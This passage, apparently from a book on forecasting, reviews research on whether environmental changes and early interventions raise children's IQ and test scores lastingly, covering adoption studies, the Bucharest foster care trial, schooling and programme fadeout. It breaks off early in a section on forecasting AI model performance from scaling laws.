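The Iowa babies moved too early to be usefully tested beforehand. Duyme, Dumaret and Tomkiewicz (1999), in *How can we boost IQs of “dull children”?*, studied children who were old enough to be tested before they moved. They searched 5,003 French adoption files for children who had been abused or neglected in infancy, had an IQ below 86, and were adopted between the ages of four and six. Only 65 children met all the conditions. Their IQs averaged 77 before adoption.

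Children with low IQ scores before adoption averaged 91 in early adolescence. *Kids adopted late reap IQ increases* (Bower, 1999) reports averages of 86 in low-income homes, 94 in middle-income homes and 98 in high-income homes. Scores before and after adoption were correlated, so the children partly kept their rank order as the group's scores rose. Because the study admitted only low scorers, this correlation is weak evidence of how well a score at five would predict a score at thirteen among adopted children in general.

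Selecting low scorers also guarantees some regression to the mean. The curve from Breit and colleagues gives a correlation of about .63 over this period, so a group averaging 77 should rise to about 86 without any change in environment, which matches the average for children in the low-income homes. If children from such difficult backgrounds would normally average 90 rather than 100, the forecast is about 82, and even the children in low-income homes did slightly better than expected. Regression could therefore account for roughly 5 to 9 points of the 14-point gain.

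Regression to the mean cannot explain the 12-point difference between children adopted into low-income and high-income homes unless the two groups differed from the start. Agencies might have sent the most promising children to the richest families, but the children's scores before adoption were all low and varied little (SD 6.3). Even if the children who went to rich homes had scored a full SD higher, they would be expected to keep a lead of only about 4 points. For selective placement to account for the rest of the gap, the agencies would have needed to spot promise that the IQ test had missed.

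The sociologist Linda Gottfredson told Bower that abuse may have pushed the children's scores below their true IQs, which they then recovered. On this view, the study shows what ending abuse can do, but not whether a better home would help a child who already has adequate care. This is a reasonable explanation of the average gain. It explains the gap between richer and poorer homes less well, since all the children had left abuse or neglect, although children may also recover more fully in a richer home. John Loehlin, a psychologist who accepted the study as evidence of environmental influence, warned that such gains declined with age in other data. Duyme and colleagues did not know whether the gains in their study would last into adulthood.

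### Brothers who grew up apart

Comparing full siblings removes much of the doubt about what adopted children inherited. Kendler and colleagues used Swedish registers to find 436 sets of full brothers in which at least one grew up with his biological parents and at least one with adoptive parents. The IQ scores came from tests Sweden gave young men for military service at eighteen to twenty. The brothers who grew up with their biological parents averaged 92.0, and the adopted brothers averaged 96.9. After allowing for the grouping of brothers within families, the difference was 4.4 points.

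Full brothers are as alike genetically as fraternal twins, and nothing suggests that the adopted ones inherited an advantage. Parents could still have had a reason for giving up one son and keeping another. If a family was in particular trouble when the adopted son was born, his early conditions were probably worse, and the study would underestimate the benefit of adoption.

Birth dates could also have biased the comparison. The adopted brothers were born about two years later on average, so the general rise in scores over time might have favoured them by half a point. But Kendler and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,341 sets of half-brothers, in which the adopted brothers were about four years older, and the adopted brothers still scored 3.2 points higher.

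The gain depended partly on the adoptive parents' education. Kendler and colleagues rated parents' education on a five-point scale, and each extra point for the parents who raised a boy was associated with 1.7 more IQ points. Adoptive parents averaged 0.6 of a point more education than biological parents, so this difference accounts for about 1 point of the 4.4-point gain. The other 3.4 points were associated with adoption regardless of the adoptive parents' education. Agencies screened adoptive parents, and families that give up a child are often in difficulty, so the homes probably differed in ways that education does not capture.

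When the adoptive parents were much better educated than the biological parents, the adopted boy scored 7.6 points higher than his non-adopted full brother. When they were much less educated, he scored 3.8 points lower. This second result would be the most convincing evidence that the home affects scores, since it counts against the idea that adoption merely selects healthier boys, but the half-brothers did not confirm it. In the same situation, the adopted half-brother still scored 0.6 points higher.

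Nobody tested the boys before adoption, so there is little evidence here on whether individuals keep their rank. Relatives still resembled each other. The full brothers' scores correlated about .30, even though some had grown up apart, and the adopted brothers' IQs correlated .20 with the biological parents' education and .18 with the adoptive parents' education. Unlike in Iowa, selective placement was about as strong as either of these links with parental education, with a correlation of .18 between the two sets of parents.

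A gain of 4 points is much smaller than earlier studies found. Kendler and colleagues describe French research by Schiff and others on 32 children who moved at birth from very poor mothers to upper-middle-class families. These children averaged 110.6, compared with 94.5 for 20 siblings who had stayed with their mothers. The social and economic gap between the two sets of homes was much wider in the French study than in the Swedish one, and Sweden has relatively few very poor or very rich families. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on how much a child's surroundings improve, although 32 children are too few to measure that benefit exactly.

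### Foster care by lottery in Bucharest

Children who leave institutions early tend to have higher IQs than those who leave late. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reviews many such findings, all from studies that did not assign children at random. Families may well choose the liveliest babies first. If so, the children who wait longest would score lower even if the wait did no harm. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem. It is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*.

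In April 2001 the researchers began recruiting from all six institutions for young children in Bucharest. They included every child under 31 months, except those who were about to be adopted or had a serious condition such as fetal alcohol syndrome. They tested the resulting 136 children, who were 22 months old on average, and then drew names from a hat to assign 68 of them to foster families that the team had found and trained. The other 68 continued with the usual care, which mostly meant staying in the institution. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the two groups did not differ significantly at the start in age, height, weight, head circumference or developmental quotient, an IQ-like score for infants. The team also recruited 72 children of the same age who lived with their own families.

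The foster children moved at ages ranging from about six to 33 months. The researchers tested everyone at 30, 42 and 54 months. The trial ended at 54 months, and local government took over the foster care. *Early stress exposure* and *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* both report that, at 42 and 54 months, the children randomly assigned to foster care had made significantly more cognitive progress than the other children in the trial. With a trial of this size and a typical spread of scores, a gap must be about 5 IQ points to be statistically significant, so the benefit was unlikely to be trivial. The foster children still scored well below children who had never lived in an institution.

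Most of the objections to the adoption studies do not apply to this comparison. Both groups had low scores, so regression to the mean would raise both equally. The researchers could not have steered brighter children towards better homes, because they drew from a hat to choose who went. The contrast group was chosen at the start, unlike the one in Iowa.

How much the timing of the move mattered is less certain. *Early stress exposure* mentions signs that leaving early was especially helpful, but the lottery determined only whether a child got a foster family, not at what age. A child who moved at 30 months had spent longer in an institution, and gone longer without being adopted, than one who moved earlier, so the early and late movers may have differed in other ways.

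The groups also became less distinct over time. The researchers did not stop children from changing placements, and many in the usual-care group later returned to their parents, were adopted or entered government foster care. Some foster children moved again too. By about age 12, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Comparing the groups as originally randomized will therefore probably understate the benefit of family life, because many children in the usual-care group eventually lived in families. Comparing children by the time they spent in institutions would bring back the problem that those who leave may differ from those who stay.

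Researchers followed up the children at ages eight, twelve and sixteen, finishing the last round in October 2018. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* describes a later visit, at an average age of nearly nineteen, which tested how well 89 of the original 136 understood spoken language. Losing a third of the sample weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias, particularly if different kinds of children dropped out of each group. The original assignment could still affect behaviour in adolescence, when the foster care group was less irritable than the usual-care group.

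*Associations between physical growth and general cognitive functioning in international adoptees*, a small study without random assignment, offers some evidence on whether children keep their rank order after such a move. It followed 46 children who had left Eastern European institutions for American families. Their developmental scores six months after arrival predicted their cognitive scores two years later. As in Iowa, both tests came after the move.

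The Bucharest trial raised an ethical question because it left 68 children in institutions, which decades of research had linked to harm. But foster care was scarcely available in the city when the study began, and the trial created places for 68 children without taking any away from the rest. Children in the usual-care group could leave if another home became available. The children's legal guardians consented, and *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* records approval from the investigators' institutional review boards and from local commissions. A lottery is also a fair way to allocate scarce places. This defence is weaker if the team could have afforded more foster families, since it would then have been partly responsible for the shortage.

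Even a perfectly run trial of this kind is weak evidence about ordinary homes. A devoted foster mother may make a large difference to a child who has hardly any adult attention, while a similar increase in attention may make almost none in an ordinary family. The Swedish brothers provide better evidence about ordinary differences between homes, and their gains were modest.

### An extra year of school

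Almost all children in rich countries go to school, so extra schooling is a much more common change. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates of its effect on intelligence. The estimates came from 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. The average gain was 1 to 5 IQ points per additional year, depending on the research design. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the results for the three designs.

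The largest estimate, 5.2 points, comes from comparing children born just before and just after a school-entry cut-off. If a school admits children who turn six by the end of August, a child born on 31 August starts a year earlier than one born on 1 September, though they are almost the same age. Parents rarely control birth dates that precisely, so researchers can use the comparison to separate the effect of a year of school from that of growing a year older. But they usually have to compare the children while one is still a year ahead in school, so the estimate may not show how much of the gain will last.

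Another design uses laws that lengthen compulsory schooling, and studies of this kind found an average gain of 2.1 points for each extra year of school. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times, more or less at random. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of over 100,000 Norwegian men that found a gain of 3.7 points per extra year on a military test at nineteen. This is good evidence that the gain can last for several years after the extra schooling. The estimate applies mainly to boys who would otherwise have left early, because the others would have stayed anyway.

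The weakest design produced the smallest estimate, 1.2 points. It compares people who had the same earlier IQ score but went on to different amounts of education. No lottery, birthday or law determined who continued, so the comparison relies on the early score to account for existing differences in ability, which an unreliable score can't fully do. Suppose that people who take another year of education have a true ability 6 points higher on average than those who stop, and that the early test has a reliability of .80 in each group. Among people with identical early scores, those who continue will still be 1.2 points more able on average before the extra year begins. Measurement error could therefore produce the whole estimate, although this doesn't prove that higher education has no effect.

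*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* estimated the effect of schooling on intelligence using genetic variants associated with longer schooling, which are inherited roughly at random. It found a gain of 0.16 SD, or 2.4 IQ points, for each extra year. The method works only if the variants affect intelligence through schooling alone, which is doubtful because a variant that helps the brain develop could raise both intelligence and years of schooling.

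Multiplying these figures by twelve would not show the effect of twelve years of school, because the effects seem smaller at later stages and each study measures the effect of a year or two more or less schooling than usual. Individual estimates also vary widely, and *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* cites values from 1 to 10.8 points a year.

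Researchers are also unsure what schooling improves. A child with another year of lessons knows more words and arithmetic, and many IQ tests cover both. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes such knowledge as the main thing schools teach, but suggests that lessons may also exercise memory and reasoning, or teach strategies that help with unfamiliar problems. As with the Flynn effect, a higher total score does not show that general ability has improved. Researchers would need to check whether scores rise across many different tests, including tests unlike anything in the classroom. The distinction matters less to a school that wants to forecast reading, since a larger vocabulary helps with reading whether or not general ability has changed.

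## Whether a raised early score leads to higher later scores

Most of the adopted children were still living in their new homes when psychologists retested them. Other help for young children is usually much shorter. A preschool may teach extra mathematics for a year, and the children then go to the schools they would have attended anyway. If high early scores cause high later ones, any gain from that year should still show in the children's scores long after it ends.

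Psychologists call the expected process *skill building*: a child who counts well at four should find addition easier, and then multiplication.

### The forecast from school-entry mathematics

Much of the evidence for skill building comes from correlations. In *School Readiness and Later Achievement*, Greg Duncan and colleagues (2007) analysed six studies that followed children from around the start of school. Among children with similar family backgrounds and similar scores on other early measures, those who started 1 SD ahead in mathematics were on average .42 SD ahead in mathematics later, or about 6 points on an IQ-style scale.

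Duncan and colleagues meant these controls to isolate the effect of the early skills. That works only if the controls capture every important cause of both scores, and Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, argue that nobody can prove this without an experiment. In their example from health research, when official advice about something like vitamins changes, the link between taking them and being healthy sometimes changes too, probably because health-conscious people are the ones who follow the new advice. Adjusting for income, smoking and similar measures does not remove the shift. Controls for a child's home and abilities could likewise miss a cause of both scores.

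*Early Numeracy and Mathematics Development*, a more recent correlational study by Liu, Peng and Yan, makes the stronger claim that early numeracy probably has a snowballing effect on later learning, and that teaching it before school may bring long-term benefits. The study pooled 54 studies with over 58,000 students. Early numeracy, which includes counting, comparing numbers and simple sums, correlated .49 with mathematics scores at least six months later. The correlation was higher when the gap between tests was longer, after allowing for other differences between the studies.

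If they are right, a gain from early teaching should grow over the years. But the correlation could instead rise because later mathematics tests depend more on general abilities that were already helping the same children at four. Liu and colleagues also found that early numeracy predicted word problems better than plain calculation, and word problems require reading and reasoning as well as arithmetic.

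### The TRIAD trial

In *Risky Business*, Bailey and colleagues compared the correlational forecast with the results of an experiment. They were partly checking their own work, since Duncan was one of them and others in the group had published similar estimates.

In the experiment, the TRIAD trial, researchers randomly assigned 42 schools in poor neighbourhoods of Buffalo and Boston to three groups. Some schools kept their usual preschool mathematics. Others adopted Building Blocks, a curriculum that took 15 to 30 minutes a day and covered topics such as counting and geometry. The rest adopted Building Blocks and also trained their kindergarten and first-grade teachers to build on it. Bailey and colleagues left out this last group and compared the other two, which had 834 children in 30 schools. Their comparison therefore tests the effect of one year of the curriculum without added support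 in later grades.

At the end of preschool, the children in the Building Blocks schools were .63 SD ahead of the control children. On an IQ-style scale that would be 9.5 points, a large effect for a preschool programme.

To get the correlational forecast, Bailey and colleagues used only the control schools. They calculated how much higher children scored in later years for each additional SD in mathematics at the end of preschool, holding constant factors including their score at preschool entry, age, ethnicity and mother's education. They then divided the actual differences between the Building Blocks and control schools by .63 to find what a 1 SD boost would have led to, assuming that larger boosts fade in proportion.

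| Time of test | Forecast from correlations | Result of the trial, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| End of preschool | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| End of kindergarten | .57 | .46 |
| End of first grade | .58 | .22 |
| Autumn of fourth grade | .47 | .08 |
| Spring of fourth grade | .49 | −.02 |
| Spring of fifth grade | .39 | .14 |

The correlational forecast was close to the actual result after one year, so the method would have looked reliable if the trial had ended then. But it predicted that about half of the boost would remain by fourth grade, and almost none did.

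The fifth-grade figures are much weaker evidence against the forecast than the two fourth-grade results. The fifth-grade effect of .14 is not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from about −.09 to .39, so it only just excludes the forecast. (The article's text puts that forecast above .40, but the supplementary figures give .39.) Bailey and colleagues also mention that another analysis of the trial, using a different statistical model, found a significant effect in fifth grade. About 40% of the children were missing from the later tests, but equal shares had left each group, so the losses probably don't explain the difference between the forecasts and the results.

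### Early mathematics also predicts later reading

Bailey and colleagues found a further reason for doubt without an experiment. They used a *falsification test*, in which researchers look for a relationship that should be weak if their explanation is right. If early mathematics predicts later mathematics because each skill helps the child learn the next, it should predict reading much less well.

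The data come from a large national sample of American children who started kindergarten in 1998. Mathematics scores at entry correlated .71 with mathematics scores in third grade and .66 in fifth grade. Their correlations with reading scores in those grades were almost as high, at .65 and .63. Learning to count could help a child read a little, but it is unlikely to help reading as much as arithmetic. A more plausible explanation is that some lasting influence, such as general ability or a supportive home, affects both subjects. Early mathematics scores correlated only .15 to .20 with how well children behaved in class, so that influence does not improve everything equally.

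The similarity is less striking in the estimates that include controls. Duncan and colleagues found that a 1 SD lead in early mathematics predicted a lead of .42 SD in later mathematics but only .26 SD in later reading. Some of the .16 SD difference could come from children building on their early mathematics skills. But early mathematics also predicted later reading more strongly than early reading predicted later mathematics (.10 SD). Learning mathematics seems unlikely to help reading more than learning to read helps mathematics, so the early mathematics test probably reflected more of the children's general ability than the early reading test did.

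In the TRIAD trial, Building Blocks raised scores on some measures of spoken language, but these gains were much smaller than those in mathematics and did not extend to other tests of early reading.

### How much of a gain carries over

The correlational forecast failed, but a different analysis of correlations by Bailey and colleagues was more accurate. It used the state-trait model, in which a temporary boost to early scores can fade even while early and later scores remain highly correlated.

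They averaged estimates from three sets of data, including the two groups of American children in the 2014 mathematics study. The model implied that about 35% of a boost carries over from one year to the next. They then estimated the same percentage from experiments by dividing each programme's effect at the end of a year by its effect at the start. In TRIAD's first year this was .29 ÷ .63, or 46%. The average across TRIAD, another trial of the same curriculum and a trial of mathematics tutoring was 44%.

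| Years after a 1 SD boost | 35% carried over | 44% carried over | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .35 | .44 | .46 |
| 2 | .12 | .19 | .22 |
| 5 | .01 | .02 | −.02 |

The agreement is impressive, but the figures are not fully independent, because TRIAD contributed heavily to the 44% and its children made up one of the three data sets behind the 35%. The individual estimates also varied widely, from 4% to 58% in the state-trait analyses and from 22% to 67% in the trials. Rather than rely on either average, it is safer to say that somewhere between a third and a half of a gain in early mathematics lasts from one year to the next.

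Bailey and colleagues suggest that the trials may have given the higher figure because the model is slightly wrong, or because the programmes briefly improved something else, such as motivation or spoken language, which then helped with mathematics. In the second case, the 35% could be an accurate estimate of skill building, but the 44% would still be more useful to a school, which wants to know how much of the programme's whole effect remains.

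These estimates affect how to update a forecast after a child has had help. Suppose a tutor works with the girl whose score of 80 at four gave a forecast of 88 at twelve, and raises her score to 90. The same formula now gives a forecast of 94, but it describes children who reached 90 without a tutor. If 44% of the remaining gain carries over each year, almost none of the tutor's 10 points is left after eight years, and 88 is still the better forecast. This is only a rough guide, because the rate comes from mathematics trials and the calculation assumes that the tutor changed nothing lasting. It still shows how coaching a child on a test can make the test predict her later score less accurately.

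Children with the same score can also differ in what they know. A child who reached 90 without tutoring may have spent years playing with numbers at home and practised what she knows in many situations. The tutored girl may have learned enough to answer the same questions without that experience. Bailey and colleagues point out that the two children could score differently later even if everyone treated them identically from then on.

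### Fadeout in other trials

*Fadeout*, the shrinking of a programme's effect after the programme ends, is common well beyond preschool mathematics. In *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025) combined 87 randomized trials of programmes for children from birth to fourteen, in areas such as reading, social skills and avoiding drugs. The average effect was .30 SD at the end of a programme, .21 six to twelve months later, and .07 after one to two years. The set of trials changed between these points, so the averages do not follow the same children throughout. Trials with longer follow-ups had also started with larger effects.

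Watts and colleagues therefore also matched each effect to a later effect on the same measure. Their results for six to twelve months after a programme give a simple formula:

expected later effect = .06 + .46 × effect at the end of the programme

They suggest halving the initial effect as a reasonable guess, but their formula gives a smaller reduction for an average programme. An effect of .30 would shrink to about .20, so two-thirds would remain. An effect of .15 would shrink only to .13, and one of .60 would fall to .34.

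Small effects seem to last better than large ones, but part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. Some of the first results were lucky or unlucky, so the .46 would tend to fall and the .06 to rise. Luck can't explain why the average effect across all the trials fell, though, unless researchers chose trials for follow-up because their first results were good.

*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) compared how well gains in the two kinds of skill lasted in 86 trials with 56,662 participants. Six to twelve months after the programmes ended, gains of the same initial size had lasted about equally well for both. At one to two years, cognitive gains had if anything lasted slightly better, although researchers have often hoped that social and emotional gains would last longer. *Timing Matters*, an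 article on reading progress, gives the share of cognitive gains remaining as 45% in the earlier period and 18% in the later one. If 45% remains after one interval, about 20% should remain after two, so the later figure is close to what steady decay would produce.

Individual trials do not always match the average. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* describes REDI, a preschool programme whose gains in vocabulary and early literacy faded after the children started school, while its social and emotional gains lasted until the end of elementary school. Without the 86 trials, REDI would look like good evidence that social and emotional skills are the ones to target.

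IQ gains fade as well. John Protzko (2015) pooled 39 randomized trials of attempts to raise children's intelligence, with more than 7,500 participants in total, and found that the gains disappeared over time. The most famous case is the Perry Preschool Program, which began in Michigan in the 1960s and studied 123 poor children. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025) write in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* that the program raised IQ by more than 10 points at first, but the advantage had faded to about zero by third grade.

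The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina is a partial exception. It gave poor children full-day care and teaching from infancy until they were five. Their average IQ was more than 10 points above the control group's in the preschool years and still about 4 points above it at twenty-one. The project had only about 110 children, so the size of the lasting gain is uncertain. It also started much earlier and lasted much longer than a typical programme, and many of the control children had far less support than poor American children usually have now.

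Larger and more recent trials have produced weaker results. The Head Start Impact Study used lotteries to decide which of nearly 5,000 children were offered places in Head Start, the American government's preschool programme for poor families. The early gains were small, and by the end of third grade few differences remained. A trial of Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten programme included almost 3,000 children. Those who won a place by lottery were ahead at the start of school, but by sixth grade they scored lower on state tests than those who had not won one.

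Fadeout alone cannot explain the Tennessee result, because an effect that fades approaches zero but does not become negative. Unless the negative result was due to chance, something about the programme, or about what other children did instead of attending it, must have put those who attended at a disadvantage later. The early test scores did not predict this disadvantage.

The benefit measured in all these trials depends on what the control children did instead. When Perry began, most of them stayed at home. In the Head Start trial, many control children went to another preschool. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* notes that modern trials with such control groups often find smaller benefits. These trials compare one preschool with whatever else was available, so the difference may be small even if both help the children a lot.

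### Why the gains fade

Fadeout can happen because the control children catch up, even if no one forgets anything. Suppose children in a programme can answer 60 questions when it ends and the control children can answer 50. A year later the two groups can answer 82 and 80. Both groups learned during the year, but the control children learned more, so the gap shrank from 10 questions to 2.

An early advantage is likely to fade in basic skills that every school teaches. Almost all ten-year-olds can count to ten, so those who learned early no longer stand out. *Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last*, which reports a four-year follow-up, notes that schools teach letters and their sounds systematically, so children who missed the preschool programme may learn them soon afterwards.

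Protzko found that the gap closed because the programme children lost their IQ advantage, not because the control children's IQs rose. This counts against the idea that ordinary schools raised the control children's position among their peers. It is still compatible with the control children having learned faster than the programme children after the programme ended, because IQ is measured relative to others of the same age. A child whose IQ falls may know more than before but have learned more slowly than those others.

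If schools close the gap by teaching the control children what the others already know, harder lessons for the programme children might keep it open. The third group of schools in TRIAD provides some evidence. There, kindergarten and first-grade teachers had training in how to build on Building Blocks. By the end of first grade, according to an earlier analysis that Bailey and colleagues cite, the gain had faded by about 30% in these schools, compared with about 60% in the schools that adopted only the preschool curriculum. (Their own analysis implies a fall of nearly 80% for the second group, so the exact rates depend on the method.)

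This supports the view that a gain fades partly because the child returns to an unchanged environment. The evidence is stronger than a correlation because schools were randomly assigned to receive the follow-through. It is less clear that the later teaching preserved the preschool gain. Better-trained first-grade teachers might have raised scores even among children who had never used Building Blocks, and the trial had no group that received only the follow-through.

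A better school could also speed up fadeout, because it might do most for the children who start behind. An advantage may therefore last longest in a school that teaches advanced material to the children who are ready for it, and disappear quickly in one that focuses on bringing everyone to the same standard. The second school isn't necessarily worse, since its pupils may all know more at the end.

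The third common explanation is that programmes raise scores by teaching something too narrow. A teacher who drills children on the kinds of question in a test will raise their scores on that test but teach them little that helps with anything else. This criticism partly applies to TRIAD, because the designers of Building Blocks had also helped to develop the test that measured its effects. If some of the .63 SD was specific to that test, both the real boost and the later fadeout were smaller than measured.

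But the gain covered several skills. Children in the Building Blocks schools were ahead by .67 SD in geometry, .45 in counting, .36 in patterns and .20 in measurement, all of which earlier research had found to predict later mathematics. The test also correlated .74 with a separate, widely used test of applied problems. The researchers' switch to a written test in fourth grade also can't explain most of the fadeout, because the effect had already fallen from .63 to .14 SD by first grade on the original test.

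Other trials also give little support to the narrow-skill explanation. Researchers call a skill *constrained* if there is a limited amount to learn, as with the letters of the alphabet, and *unconstrained* if it can keep growing, as vocabulary can. On this explanation, gains in unconstrained skills should last longer, because schoolmates cannot quickly finish learning them. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, found no sign of this six to twelve months after programmes ended, and in some analyses gains in constrained skills lasted slightly longer. However, nearly all of their measures concerned reading and language, and a year may be too short for the difference to appear.

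Part of the decline could come from expressing effects in standard deviations (SD). If one group can answer 6 more questions than another when the SD is 10, the effect is .6 SD. If children's scores have spread out by the next test so that the SD is 20, the same 6 questions equal only .3 SD. Bailey et al. (2020) nevertheless concluded from a review of the evidence that fadeout is not merely a product of measurement. In TRIAD's fourth-grade results, the gap was so small that rescaling would change it little.

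Bailey et al. also concluded that whether gains last depends on the skills a programme targets, the opportunities available afterwards, and how well the programme fits with later teaching. These ideas are reasonable, but they have not yet helped anyone predict which gains will last. Watts and colleagues tried to predict persistence from a programme's features, such as its length, the children's age, the skills it taught and whether it involved parents. Persistence varied considerably between trials, and these features explained very little of the variation. Gains appeared to last somewhat better in programmes for older children and in those that concentrated on one kind of skill, but with so many comparisons we would expect a few such differences by chance.

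Of 199 effects that were larger than .20 SD at the end of a programme, only 37 had not shrunk a year later. Watts and colleagues found nothing obvious that those 37 had in common. Some of the 37 probably appeared to last only because chance error raised the later measurement. Watts and colleagues also had little information about the children's later schools, so their analysis is a weak test of whether a better school helps a gain to last.

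### Why fadeout does not prove that ability is fixed

Someone who believes that ability is fixed might see fadeout as confirmation that each child has a natural level and that a programme raises the score above it only temporarily. The state-trait model may seem to support this view.

But Bailey and colleagues warn that the model's lasting factor, which is probably partly environmental, may be changeable. TRIAD altered up to half an hour of a four-year-old's day for one school year. In a separate analysis, Watts and others found that it had substantially raised mathematics scores but had no detectable effect on the lasting factor. This result is weak evidence about whether the factor would change for a child whose family moves, or whose schools improve every year from kindergarten onwards.

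We would expect fadeout if the environment had a large effect on scores, but only while it lasted. As in the earlier example of the family that moves, a single boost can shrink to almost nothing even where a lasting move to better schools would keep scores higher. Adoption is closer to a lasting move, which may be one reason adopted children often show gains at ages when preschool gains have usually faded.

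Fadeout does count against the more specific belief that a high early score itself keeps later scores high. If that were the main reason for the correlation, raising the early score should have raised later scores by about as much as the correlation implied. In TRIAD, it did so for only one year. People who want lasting change therefore have more reason to look for ways to change the conditions that persist than to focus on raising the score at one age.

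A gain that fades still has some value. A six-year-old who can follow her mathematics lessons has a better year than one who can't, whatever they score at ten. A gain may also matter if it lasts until someone makes a decision about the child. For example, if a school sorts children into streams at seven, a gain that lasts until then could put a child in a higher stream and keep her there after the gain has faded.

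### Benefits in adulthood

Some programmes appear to have benefited children in adulthood even though their test gains had faded or never appeared. In 2023 Gray-Lobe and colleagues reported on lotteries for places in Boston's public preschools. Children who won a place went further in education than those who lost, although the two groups had similar test scores in elementary school. Hart and colleagues use this result to introduce their review of adult outcomes because it is hard to explain if programmes work only by raising the skills that schools test.

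They found 29 US programmes for which researchers had randomly assigned children and measured them both at the end of the programme and as adults. The adult measures, taken about fourteen years later on average, included education, employment, crime, health and drug use. With each programme counted once, the average effect fell from .14 SD at the end of the programme to .07 after six to twelve months, .06 after one to two years and .04 in adulthood.

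On these figures, a small effect remained after the first year or two, and the adult effect was about the same size, so the benefits did not vanish and then return. An effect this small can still matter, since .05 SD in these programmes was equivalent to about 3 percentage points more young people enrolling in college. The adult average rises to .11 SD when every outcome counts separately, which gives more weight to programmes that reported many outcomes, and neither way of averaging is obviously correct. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

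Researchers tend to follow children into adulthood only when a programme's early results were promising, so these 29 programmes may be better than most. Selective reporting can exaggerate the effects further. Perry is known partly for a reduction in crime among the boys who attended, which accounted for much of its estimated financial return. Anderson (2008) reanalysed the data, taking account of the many outcomes and subgroups, and found only weak evidence for that effect.

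When a randomized trial finds a lasting benefit in adulthood, it shows that the programme caused the benefit but not how. A temporary gain may have led to a lasting opportunity. KIPP, a network of American charter schools, tries to raise pupils' achievement enough in middle school for them to enter a strong high school. If that works, the high school may produce the adult benefit even if the original test gain fades. Alternatively, many small changes in skills, friendships and confidence may support one another, even though each is too small for a test to detect. Hart and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but say that the evidence can't yet confirm it.

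If test gains were the main route to adult success, the programmes with the largest early gains should have the largest adult effects. Hart and colleagues found some relationship between the two, but not a strong one. With only 29 programmes and very different measures, they could easily have missed a stronger link.

Adult benefits are weak evidence that a programme permanently raised the ability the early test measured, because the programme may have helped in other ways. A young woman from the Boston lottery may have gone to college because preschool made her more comfortable in classrooms, even if it never raised her test scores. Someone forecasting education from early test scores would miss this benefit, and a school that judged the programme only by third-grade scores would have concluded that it had failed.

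## Forecasting an AI model's later performance from early results

In the preschool trials, researchers could compare a correlational forecast with what happened after an intervention raised the early scores. Forecasts for AI models still rest mostly on correlations. Developers and outside researchers make them using four main methods.

| Method | Predictor | Criterion | Cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
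| Fitting a curve from small models to large ones | Size, amount of training text, or early measure of text prediction | A larger model's performance | Models of different sizes |
| Reading an early checkpoint | A measurement during training | The result later in training or after fine-tuning | Training runs |
| Predicting one benchmark from others | Scores on a few benchmarks | The same model's score on another benchmark | Finished models |
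| Extending a trend | Release date | The performance of leading models at a later date | Leading models released so far |

### From small models to large ones

Developers usually start with *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words that come next. *Perplexity* expresses the same thing on another scale, where lower is also better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

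A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or computing power. A common version is

loss = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the amount of training text. E is the *irreducible loss*, the part that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A developer estimates the other letters from small models and then puts in the size of the planned one.

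Suppose there is so much training text that we can ignore the last term. A model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 2.8, and one with 100 million has a loss of 2.4. If E is 2.0, the size term has halved from 0.8 to 0.4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, a model with 10 billion parameters will have a loss of 2.1. But if E is 1.6, the size term has fallen by only a third, from 1.2 to 0.8, and the same reasoning gives 1.96. Both curves fit the small models exactly, and E is hard to estimate until the models are large enough for the curve to flatten.

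A developer also wants to know what the model will be able to do, which loss does not directly measure. The usual second step is to relate loss to the score on a task, for example with

task score = k × e^(c × loss) + m

If this holds, the scores form a straight line when plotted against e^(c × loss), and the developer can extend the line to the loss expected of the larger model.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such lines appear. They re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found a close fit for 18 (39%). On some of the other tasks, scores got worse as loss improved, or changed direction partway. On others, scores were very noisy, had no visible trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly. A sudden rise is especially hard to forecast because a line fitted to the earlier models misses it.

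The text used to measure loss could also change the result. Some of the models had trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on code, the C4 models looked much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which asks questions in the form of a conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which training collection looked better. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, so models trained on it predict code well without necessarily doing better on ordinary language.

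The same task could behave differently in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose steadily as loss improved in one study but changed direction in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models had fairly similar losses, while the other found a trend across a wider range of losses. This problem is called range restriction. It also arises when a school tests whether entrance scores predict examination results, because it has results only for the pupils it admitted.

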